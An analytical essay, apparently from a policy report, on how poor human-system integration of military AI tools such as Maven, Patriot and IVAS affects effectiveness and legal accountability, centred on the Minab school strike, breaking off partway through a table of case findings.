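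Checking targets might take less time than commanders fear. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare two images, checking 1,000 fixed sites would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Some sites would take longer, because a change of use is not always visible from above. Commanders could also object that they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and that a delay might have led to American deaths. This argument is strong for a missile launcher that may fire or move within the hour. It is weaker for a building, though the people and equipment inside might leave.

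Warnings also lose their effect if they are too common. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carry the same message about old data. Reviewing each for one minute would take an officer ten hours, so she would be tempted to approve them all together. The reports do not say how many Iranian targets carried warnings or whether officers approved them in groups. A better system would sort the warnings by the age of the record and the number of civilians nearby, and require the officer to name the new evidence that justified each approval. It would also keep the warning on the file, where the lawyer and the launch crew could see it. Commanders could keep a faster procedure for targets that posed an immediate threat.

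None of this works unless someone is assigned to check. Palantir did not consider checking its responsibility, some of Centcom's staff expected the software to do it, and the civilian-harm team was not involved. Military Times reports that Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Centcom, said a commander will ultimately be held responsible for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". But a commander cannot personally compare 1,000 pairs of photographs. The Pentagon would need to name the person who confirms each site's current use. It would also need to teach operators which checks Maven does not perform.

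Somebody also has to be responsible for the connections between systems. The analyst's note from 2019 would have been much easier to find if a search by the school's coordinates had covered every intelligence system. Matching by name might not work, because one system may list a school while another lists a numbered military site. Software could collect every note about places within, say, 200 metres of the aim point, and an analyst could discard the irrelevant ones. This would take some minutes for each site, but Maven had already saved the planners hours.

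## What poor integration costs in military effectiveness

The planning time an AI system saves is easy to count, but the losses from poor integration are harder to add up because they fall on different people and budgets, and some can't be converted into money. A lost jet has a price, but a force that switches off its own missile battery appears to lose nothing until an enemy missile arrives.

The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg mistook returning American jets for missiles and shot one down. The Navy did not disclose the value of the lost F/A-18F, according to The Aviationist, but it valued another lost on the same deployment at $60 million. It also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system. The accident did not cause all of that expense, since the Navy would have had to make the corrections eventually, but making them earlier might have saved the jet. The crew also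 wasted two interceptor missiles. Their number probably mattered more than their price, because a warship carries a fixed supply and cannot easily reload at sea.

The two Patriot fratricides of 2003 killed three airmen, and the Air Force's restrictions then effectively took the batteries out of the war. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. John Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it replaced the makeshift precaution of keeping launchers on standby.

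That late redesign gave crews new controls and procedures to learn. Hawley does not say how much this cost, but he cites research suggesting that operators of such systems need several years of full-time practice to become competent. Many Patriot crews also needed remedial lessons before they could use the Army's advanced training facility.

Missed threats are the hardest failures to count, since an operator who ignores a correct warning may never learn that it was correct. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets in the West Point aircraft-recognition experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of 516 trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent. The true rate of refusal is probably much lower, because the 516 trials seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine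 chance of AI advice in each, so they would have received advice in about 524 rounds in total, whether or not their first answers were correct.

### A headset that soldiers did not want

The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) shows what a military can lose when soldiers reject their equipment. Microsoft built a see-through display that could show images from thermal and low-light sensors and the view from a soldier's rifle sight. Soldiers wore it with a computer, a radio and three batteries. The Army planned to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with IVAS. AI software came later, when the defence company Anduril added its Lattice system.

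In December 2020 the Pentagon allowed the Army to buy up to 10,000 IVAS headsets, although earlier tests had found problems that the Army still had to fix. In the main field test, in mid-2022, an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a summary by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). The company did better with its usual equipment. On a firing range where soldiers moved in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them.

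Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea, eyestrain or neck strain. C4ISRNET's *Microsoft's mixed reality goggles left troops with headaches* (2022) reports symptoms after less than three hours of use. Soldiers also complained that they could not tell friend from foe, a serious fault in equipment meant to improve situational awareness. They knew their old equipment better, which may explain part of the gap but would not explain the nausea. The sample was also small, with one company running three missions. The test director asked for improvements but did not call the device a failure.

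The Pentagon's inspector general had already warned that the Army might be buying IVAS for soldiers who would not use it. Programme officials had not set a minimum level of user acceptance, because Army policy did not require one. The inspector general wrote that buying IVAS without that acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion, according to Janes. All three recommendations were still unresolved when the DoD Inspector General (2022) asked the Army for further comments by 19 May, and the field test began that month.

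The actual loss has been much smaller, because the Army stopped. Task & Purpose reports that it spent over a billion dollars on nearly 10,000 headsets, or more than $100,000 each. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army to place nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets in storage* cites a Government Accountability Office (GAO) figure of $1.8 billion for the programme's development so far. In June 2026, GAO reported that three acquisition efforts over eight years had produced no operational capability and that the headsets would go into storage, though some might be used for testing. According to Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026), auditors also noted that soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than existing equipment.

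Anduril took over the contract from Microsoft in April 2025. The Army then cancelled its assessment of the next version and, according to DOT&E, does not intend to test, produce or field any IVAS variant. Soldier Borne Mission Command replaces IVAS. Army officials told Task & Purpose that they had decided against fielding the first 10,000 headsets after hearing from soldiers, but the Army had already bought them. Poor integration accounts for only part of the cost, since the unreliable hardware and weak low-light sensors would have needed repair in any case.

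### Whether people and AI do better together

IVAS made soldiers worse at tasks they could already do. A person using decision support software may also do worse than the software would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The researchers measured each difference in Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. On average, human-AI combinations scored 0.23 below the better of the human or the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test where scores typically vary by 10 points, that is a loss of 2.3 points. The combinations scored 0.64 above people working without AI.

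How well the combination performed depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In the same experiment's bird-recognition task, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine.

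Generative AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 newer papers and found that people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone. These figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference.

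Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments in the 2024 review gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the review's 74 papers and found that participants were told whether their answers were right in only 10. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the person and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they scored 0.30 above, although the range of uncertainty included zero. No experiment had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

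If the researchers are right, combat is a bad place to learn because a targeting officer may wait months to find out what was in a building, or never find out. She would need exercises in which instructors know the answers and tell her after each decision.

None of these results comes from soldiers at war. The 2024 review drew on doctors, students and paid online workers, among others, and its results varied greatly between experiments. There is also a good objection to comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone. An armed force that must keep a person in the decision, for legal or ethical reasons, cannot choose the AI alone. Its practical alternative is often a person without AI, and in both reviews the combination did better than that.

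### Why a more accurate algorithm may not help the unit

An invented example shows how better software can produce worse decisions. A classifier is right 90 per cent of the time. Its operator is right 60 per cent of the time and replaces one in five of the classifier's answers with her own, without knowing which are wrong. Together they are right in 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 per cent of cases. Developers then raise the classifier's accuracy to 94 per cent, but the new version is harder to understand and the operator overrules it twice as often. Together they are now right in 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 60, or about 80 per cent, of cases. The unit's decisions have become almost four points less accurate, even though the contractor can report a four-point improvement in the classifier.

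If the operator could recognise the classifier's mistakes, her interventions would raise overall accuracy, so she isn't necessarily the problem. She needs evidence and training to recognise them, and the contractor's accuracy figure doesn't show whether she has either.

The figure may also not hold outside the test. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained to identify flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston. It would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The paper advises commanders to judge the person and the machine as a single system in the setting where they will work.

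Even when the software and its operator perform better, the unit may not be able to use the improvement. A battery with ammunition for ten attacks a day gains little from software that finds 40 real targets instead of 25, unless the software also helps the crew choose the ten most important ones.

### The evidence for savings

Well-integrated software can save armed forces a great deal of work. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Emelia Probasco, write that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven targeting system, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000.

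They do not explain how anyone measured this. A fair test would give both groups similar targets, count the same jobs in both staffs and record errors as well as output. The 2,000 were "support staff", and it is unclear whether the 20 included people in equivalent roles. Communications and sensors also improved over those two decades, so Maven may not account for all of the difference. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100. That is also the ratio of 2,000 to 20, so both claims may come from the same comparison.

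The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) reports that some intelligence tasks that would take people days now take hours. One of its examples is Ukraine's use of language software to translate and analyse intercepted Russian messages. The report relies on interviews, workshops and officials' statements, but this example is easy to believe because software can process thousands of messages and leave analysts to study the few that matter. That kind of division of labour was associated with better results in the 2026 review. An analyst can ask a human translator to check an important message before anyone acts on it.

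The evidence for savings in handling information is therefore stronger than the evidence for a hundredfold gain in targeting. Even a tenfold saving would matter to a short-staffed headquarters, provided its decisions did not get worse.

### Why speed is a poor measure

Suppose an enemy missile launcher stays in one place for 30 minutes. A unit takes 10 minutes to find it, 5 to check the identification, 25 to get approval and 5 to fire, for a total of 45 minutes. New software cuts the time to find the launcher to 1 minute, but the whole process still takes 36 minutes and the launcher escapes.

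If the unit also cuts approval to 10 minutes, the total falls to 21 and the attack arrives in time. Dropping the five-minute check would bring the total to 16, but the unit would gain nothing against this launcher because it was already fast enough. It would also lose its chance to catch a lorry misidentified as a launcher. A headquarters that reports only its average time from detection to attack would record this as another improvement.

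The value of speed depends on the deadline, so a useful measure would be the share of real threats the unit stops in time, reported alongside the number of wrongful attacks.

### The trade between missed threats and wrongful attacks

Improving one of those two numbers usually worsens the other. Most classifiers give each object a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the software calls it a threat. Suppose 50 of 1,000 approaching objects are threats, and the crew fires at everything the software calls a threat. With a strict setting, the crew stops 35 threats and attacks 5 harmless aircraft, while with a loose setting it stops 48 threats and attacks 95 harmless aircraft.

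The loose setting stops 13 more threats but makes 90 more wrongful attacks, so it is the better choice only if missing a threat is more than about seven times as bad as a wrongful attack. If *M* is the harm from missing a threat and *W* the harm from a wrongful attack, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when the probability of a threat exceeds *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*). That threshold is 50 per cent when the two harms are equal and 90 per cent when a wrongful attack is nine times as bad. Every setting implies a ratio between the two harms, though few commanders would want to write it down. The law also forbids some attacks whatever the result of this calculation.

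Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that leaders should settle this balance when they design the system. He gives the example of soldiers looking for a white van that may carry explosives. An operator who has only the information the software has, and less time to process it, is unlikely to correct its errors reliably. Santoro would have her watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong instead of overruling individual decisions. He answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for rules made in advance by arguing that a stressed person would also struggle with a new situation.

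His argument is persuasive when the operator has no evidence of her own, but weaker when she has some. A balance chosen in advance can also be wrong for the war being fought, as Patriot's was in 2003. Leaders can set the initial balance, but someone in the field needs the authority and information to change it as the threat changes.

Better integration can reduce both missed threats and attacks on harmless aircraft. If the crew in the example had working identification equipment and a current flight schedule, it might stop 48 threats and attack only 5 harmless aircraft. Moving the old threshold could not achieve this, because stopping more threats that way would also mean attacking more harmless aircraft.

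## Who can be held accountable in law and ethics

A commander who lets software classify aircraft as threats on weaker evidence accepts that the system will attack more harmless aircraft. If it attacks an airliner, the passengers' families may seek compensation, a prosecutor a conviction, and a legislature the removal of an official. Each has to prove something different, often about a different person. Poor human-system integration makes most of these cases harder to prove because it tends to separate the people who know about a danger from those who could prevent the harm.

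### The state and its duty to verify targets

In principle, the state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a claimant must show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The acts of soldiers on duty count as the state's, even when they exceed their orders. The claimant does not have to identify the operator at fault, or prove that anyone intended harm unless the broken rule requires it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) adds that a government that violates the laws of war must make full reparation. It must also investigate war crimes by its forces and prosecute where appropriate.

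The key duty in targeting, set out in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, is to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Human Rights Watch treats the duty as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a wrong decision is not automatically a breach. A ship's crew with 80 seconds can check less than planners with several weeks.

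When integration is poor, a state can excuse itself by claiming that its staff made every check their screens and staffing levels allowed. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, points out in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that such platforms can flag old data. If the software did receive outdated data, she argues, the failure to set it up properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. On this view, the duty begins when somebody configures the system, long before the attack. A state could still reply that a particular improvement was too slow or costly to make before the war. That reply would be weak in the Minab case, because a recent satellite photograph showed a school.

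A state may also pay without admitting a breach. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the Vincennes shot down. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, but it did not accept legal liability.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, a fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council published its conclusions on the Minab school strike. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The missile was precise and hit the building its planners had chosen, but in law an attack is also indiscriminate if its planners do not direct it at a specific military objective. The mission found no evidence of military activity at the school.

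According to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission considered the failure to update the school's record and confirm its use to be more than negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice one that a careful person would have noticed. The mission found that the United States knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the country "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission therefore did not have to show that anyone knew the building was a school.

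The Pentagon said its investigation was continuing and declined to comment on an outside report. A White House spokeswoman said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had left the Human Rights Council, which it accused of bias, Gulf News reports. These replies criticize the institution but do not address its evidence about the school's record. In June, President Trump had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose, but even if that is true, the attack could still have been reckless.

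The mission's finding rests on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The mission cannot prosecute anyone, although courts may use its work. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined the International Criminal Court, so its prosecutor would need Iran's consent to the court's jurisdiction or a referral from the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Shalev (2026) reports in the newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. If so, the mission had to rely on evidence from outside the US government to infer what American planners knew.

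The Pentagon's unpublished report might show what they knew. A provision in the House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Straits Times reports that officials have called the inquiry all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon says it is still going on. The Pentagon can delay the start of the 30 days as long as it decides when the inquiry is complete.

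### From a reckless state to a guilty person

The mission could write that "the US" was aware of a risk, but a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was aware of it. Suppose that an analyst knows a building is now a school but not that anyone plans to attack it. A senior officer knows that many of the records on his strike list are old but has no reason to single out this one. The launch crew has only the coordinates. None of them alone knows enough to stop the attack, although together they do. If the analyst's note had appeared on the officer's screen and he had still approved the strike, a prosecutor would have a much stronger case. A badly connected database can therefore cause the deaths and also make it harder to convict the people involved.

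Bo accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failure at Minab so obvious that the people who chose the target could hardly claim they had not accepted the risk. Her argument is stronger against someone who bypassed a warning that the data was old than against a planner who never saw the warning. Unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders did bypass such a warning.

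Courts also disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In 2003, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that it was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and many lawyers read it as excluding recklessness. American commanders have tended to take the narrower view. After a US gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, General Joseph Votel said that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. On that view, a planner who sincerely believed the school was a barracks would have a defence, however careless he had been.

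### Commanders and the officials above them

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is responsible for the order. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that holds commanders responsible for crimes they did not order. A prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the people who committed the crime, had the required knowledge, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish the crime.

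Courts differ on what a commander must have known to be held responsible. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether he knew or "had reason to know", meaning he had information that should have made him inquire further. If the software dropped a warning before the file reached him, he may have had no such information. The International Criminal Court's statute also covers a military commander who "should have known", which gives a prosecutor more room to argue that the commander ought to have demanded a system in which warnings reached him.

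Command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, and an operator who honestly believed a false label on the display may not have committed one either. If the operator did not, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, even if he chose the automatic mode, accepted the faulty display and cut the training. Military discipline or removal from command may then be more realistic than a war crimes trial.

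Civilian leaders can also be held accountable politically, through impeachment. In November 2026, Representative Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. The resolution held him responsible for both the deaths at Minab and the earlier cuts to civilian-harm staff, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026). The House voted 211 to 204 to send the articles of impeachment to committee, which stopped the effort for the time being, Kime reported in *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth* (2026).

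Massie's supporters did not have to prove that Hegseth knew about a particular building, because an impeachment can treat a staffing policy as the offence. But the result depends heavily on party strength. Democrats will control the House from January and could impeach him with a simple majority. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, short of the two-thirds majority needed to convict him.

### Operators and dereliction of duty

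Dereliction of duty is easier to prove than a war crime. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor must show that a service member had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it. The failure may be wilful, negligent or due to "culpable inefficiency".

The Manual for Courts-Martial excludes failures caused by ineptitude from dereliction of duty. Its example is a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but does not shoot well enough to qualify. A sailor who does his best at an unfamiliar console and presses the wrong button might have a similar defence. If that defence succeeds, attention should move to whoever put him there without training, though that person would be derelict only if they had a duty to check that he was trained.

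Vague duties make it harder both to prosecute an operator and to defend her. If her instructions say only "monitor the system", a prosecutor cannot easily say which check she omitted, and she cannot easily show that she did enough. If the instructions told her to compare each target with an image less than 30 days old, a record of the images she opened could be used to convict or clear her. If no such image was available, or she had no time to open it, the record would be evidence that the fault lay with the people who supplied the images or set the pace.

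### Acquisition officials and integrators

The official who approved a confusing display is much harder to hold accountable. A military officer can be guilty of dereliction, and a civilian can lose a promotion or a job, but either way, someone must identify a duty the official neglected. The officials who bought the IVAS headsets without setting a minimum level of user acceptance could say they had followed Army policy.

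Private lawsuits do little to hold people accountable. When someone sues a federal employee for negligence at work, US law generally makes the government the defendant instead. The government is immune from suits over decisions that involve policy judgement, which often include the choice of a weapon's design.

Other people fit the finished software into an organisation, and *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls them integrators. They tell developers how people will use a system and make sure users can interpret what it shows. The paper argues that integrators escape notice because people tend to blame accidents on "design faults" or "user error". Encryption, for example, can be mathematically sound and still fail because of how people use it. The paper cites the Japanese navy, which reused codewords for places in 1942 and so helped American codebreakers work out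 that an attack on Midway was coming. Müller and colleagues think better integration, particularly better teaching of the users, would have led to safer habits.

Their paper concerns advice on whether to go to war, where a bad recommendation may never be exposed because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Targeting errors are easier to recognise afterwards, but the same gap exists between developers and users. To hold an integrator accountable for the unconnected databases at Minab, an investigator would have to show that the integrator was responsible for connecting them, knew or should have known the connection was missing, and had the authority and money to build it. If the Pentagon never gave anyone the job, the investigator could not show that the integrator was responsible for it.

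### Contractors and the government's specifications

American service members generally cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. The Supreme Court established this rule, known as the Feres doctrine, in *Feres v. United States* (1950). The doctrine bars claims over negligence by commanders and by the officials who chose the equipment. The injured and their families can claim military benefits without proving fault, but to seek damages they usually have to sue the manufacturer.

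*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) decides when they can. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but could not get out, and drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed. It opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it meets three conditions:

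1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The rule exists because choosing a weapon's design means trading safety against other aims, such as performance, and the government is immune for that choice. Manufacturers held liable for the same choice would pass on the cost. The protection therefore depends on whether the government actually made the choice. In the court's example, an official orders standard helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has expressed no view about the hatch, so the manufacturer has no defence on that point.

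The imaginary air base's contract, for example, specified the two-second label but not the order of the list. Suppose the contractor put new alerts at the bottom and a soldier died because the operator read an alert too late. The contractor could have met the two-second requirement and also put urgent alerts at the top, so a court could allow the family's claim. Now suppose government engineers had studied drawings of the list, discussed the order and approved it. If the contractor built what they approved and disclosed the dangers it knew about, it would probably be immune. Appeals courts have said that rubber-stamping a contractor's drawings does not count as approval.

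If the government specifies the display precisely, the soldier's family may have nobody to sue, because *Boyle* protects the contractor and *Feres* protects the government. Precise specifications are still worthwhile, since a better display may prevent the death. But officials who take over such design decisions need some other form of accountability, because the courts will not hold them accountable.

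The third condition also gives contractors a reason to disclose dangers they know about, but not to look for new ones. If a company runs a trial in which 20 operators use its display and six miss an urgent alert, it has to tell the government or risk losing its defence. It would have had nothing to disclose if it had not run the trial. The government can correct this by making such trials a contract requirement.

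The people a weapon is fired at have even less chance in court. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the government and several companies that had helped build Aegis, claiming among other things that the system was defective. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed the case. The government is immune from claims arising from combatant activities in time of war, and the court applied this immunity to the Persian Gulf in 1988 although Congress had not declared war. It reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom authorised military force is directed, even when the attack is a mistake, and it protected the companies for the same reason.

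Under that reasoning, the precision of the Aegis specification did not matter, and the families never got to argue in court that a display without a climb-or-descent indicator was defective. The Minab families would face a similar obstacle if they sued over Maven, and US law separately bars negligence claims against the government that arise in a foreign country. But *Koohi* binds only the courts in its own region, and anyone relying on it may also find *Hencely v. Fluor* relevant, since that case, which the Supreme Court heard in November 2025, concerns the same combat exception.

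As the customer, the government can still withhold payment from a contractor or sue it for breach of contract, but for this too it needs a precise requirement. The air base had no grounds for complaint under its contract, but it could have rejected the software if the contract had required operators to notice 95 per cent of hostile drones within ten seconds.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Even when no court can convict or order compensation, somebody may still deserve blame. Some philosophers doubt that this is always so. They argue that an autonomous machine can cause a death for which nobody is responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias introduced the argument in 2004:

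1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience changes the rules by which it behaves.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot always predict or control it.
4. For some of the harm it causes, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If the programmers of an autonomous weapon disclosed that it might choose the wrong targets, it seems unfair to blame them when it does. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose its targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices can be attributed to her. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such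 a weapon would be unethical, since no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

One reply is that people can be responsible because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon she knows to be unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk, even if she could not have foreseen the particular death. This answers much of Sparrow's case, but only if she knew about the risk or had a fair chance to discover it. If the developers told her that the weapon was 95 per cent accurate but not that it fails in fog, they are responsible instead. If even careful testers could not have found the flaw, the only people left to hold responsible may be the officials who approved a weapon that nobody knew how to test.

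Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility can be shared along the chain of command and with developers. Sparrow looks for one person who is fully responsible, whereas armies already divide responsibility among those who plan, authorise and carry out an operation. Sharing responsibility need not reduce each person's blame. If two engineers both skip the same safety check, each may be as much to blame as if he had skipped it alone. Shared responsibility is hard to apply in practice, because everyone in a long chain can blame someone else, and a court or disciplinary board still has to decide who did what.

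Another reply is that institutions create most of the gap. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) trace responsibility gaps to organisational and legal causes as well as technical ones. Minab supports this view. On the public evidence, the error came from an old record, and nobody had the job of confirming that the building was still military. The machine had apparently not rewritten its own rules, so Matthias's second premise does not apply. The premise does not fit Patriot's rule-based software either.

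The technical argument does not explain these older cases, though it could become stronger as armed forces use more systems that learn or fail unpredictably. An institution should not try to close its accountability gap simply by putting a name on a form. If the named person cannot do the check, the institution has someone to punish, but punishing her would be unfair.

### Command in place of control

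Much of the diplomatic debate about autonomous weapons has been about "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase is too limiting because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people manage them in detail. An officer with 30 drones cannot approve every turn. They propose "meaningful human command", based on the practice of mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, the limits and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They quote Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and her role is to make decisions and lead.

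The proposal by Hepworth and colleagues describes how an officer would work with many machines, and puts the important decisions before the mission, when there is time to think. But mission command depends on trust between people. A lieutenant can notice that his orders no longer make sense, and he can face a court martial if he ignores their limits. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts. An officer who commands machines therefore keeps accountability that she could otherwise share with her subordinates. She also needs better evidence of how the machines behave than she would need for a trained lieutenant, and a way to recall them.

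### What a human decision requires

After a wrongful attack, officials can often say truthfully that a human made the decision, but how much that means depends on what the person knew and could do. She needed to know the software's conclusion, the evidence behind it, how old that evidence was, which checks the software had not made, and roughly how often it was wrong in that day's conditions. To act on this knowledge, she needed evidence from another source and enough time to examine it. She also had to be free to refuse without being punished for slowing the operation, and her refusal had to stop the attack.

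Nobody in a war has complete information, and the law judges commanders on what was reasonably available to them at the time. The standard should therefore be a fair chance of noticing a serious error, not certainty. Someone who chose not to look, such as a commander who ordered his staff to hide warnings from him, remains responsible.

The time available to review targets can be enough to settle who can be held accountable. If an officer approved 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift, she had time to give at most 40 of them a 15-minute check. For the other 960, she relied on work done by other people or the software, and the person who set the quota knew or should have known that she would have to.

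An exercise could test whether an operator's approval makes any difference. Instructors give her 100 targeting recommendations, 20 of which they have secretly made wrong. If she approves 76 of the 80 correct ones and 19 of the 20 wrong ones, she has approved 95 per cent of each, so her approval is no evidence that a target is valid. If she approves 76 of the correct ones but only 4 of the wrong ones, she is clearly using her own judgement. An armed force that has never run such an exercise can identify who approved a strike, but it does not know whether that person was able to tell if the target was valid.

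## Where investigations place blame and what records they need

After a wrongful attack, investigators can usually identify the operator within hours from the duty roster. It may take years to find out who approved the operator's display, shortened the operator's training or left a radio link unrepaired. An investigation that stops early therefore tends to blame the operator.

### The moral crumple zone

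The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly end up protecting the system, by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light in the control room went out as if the valve had closed. The light showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. Many accounts still focused on the operators' mistakes. Elish studied a few accidents closely, so her work shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

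A case fits her description only if the blame falls on someone close to the machine who had little control over it. The collision of the destroyer McCain partly fits. The NTSB blamed the Navy's poor oversight, but the two people convicted at courts-martial were the captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training helmsmen. Both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. But the captain had considerable control, since he chose the steering mode and when to make the transfer. The Navy also removed more senior officers, including the admiral commanding its Seventh Fleet, but announced no punishment for the officials who had approved the touchscreens.

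The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado in 2003 was an exception. It found no fault with the American soldiers who fired the Patriot missile, though they were the people closest to the machine, according to McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. Nobody on the Vincennes was punished, but the official explanation still relied heavily on the crew's state of mind. Even without punishment, a navy that attributes an accident to its crew is more likely to change the training than the display.

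People can also blame technology for human failures. After the Minab school strike, some commentators suspected that Anthropic's Claude was responsible. According to an article in Lawfare, the real problem was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection". If the public accepts "the AI made a mistake" as an explanation, the officials who set up that process may never have to defend it.

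### Findings, sanctions and reforms in five cases

In the table, "none announced" means that officials have not made any sanction public. Someone may still have received a private reprimand.

| Case | Design faults identified | People sanctioned | Changes afterwards | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Aegis worked as designed, but the Pentagon's review called for better displays, especially of altitude | None; the defence secretary rejected a letter of censure for one officer | Navy research on displays and decisions under stress | Parts of the inquiry; officials confirmed only in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters |
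| Patriot, 2003 | Criteria for classifying missiles were too broad; the Tornado gave no warning of some identification failures | None announced | Weapon Safe control; training on the two fratricides | The Defense Science Board's full report |
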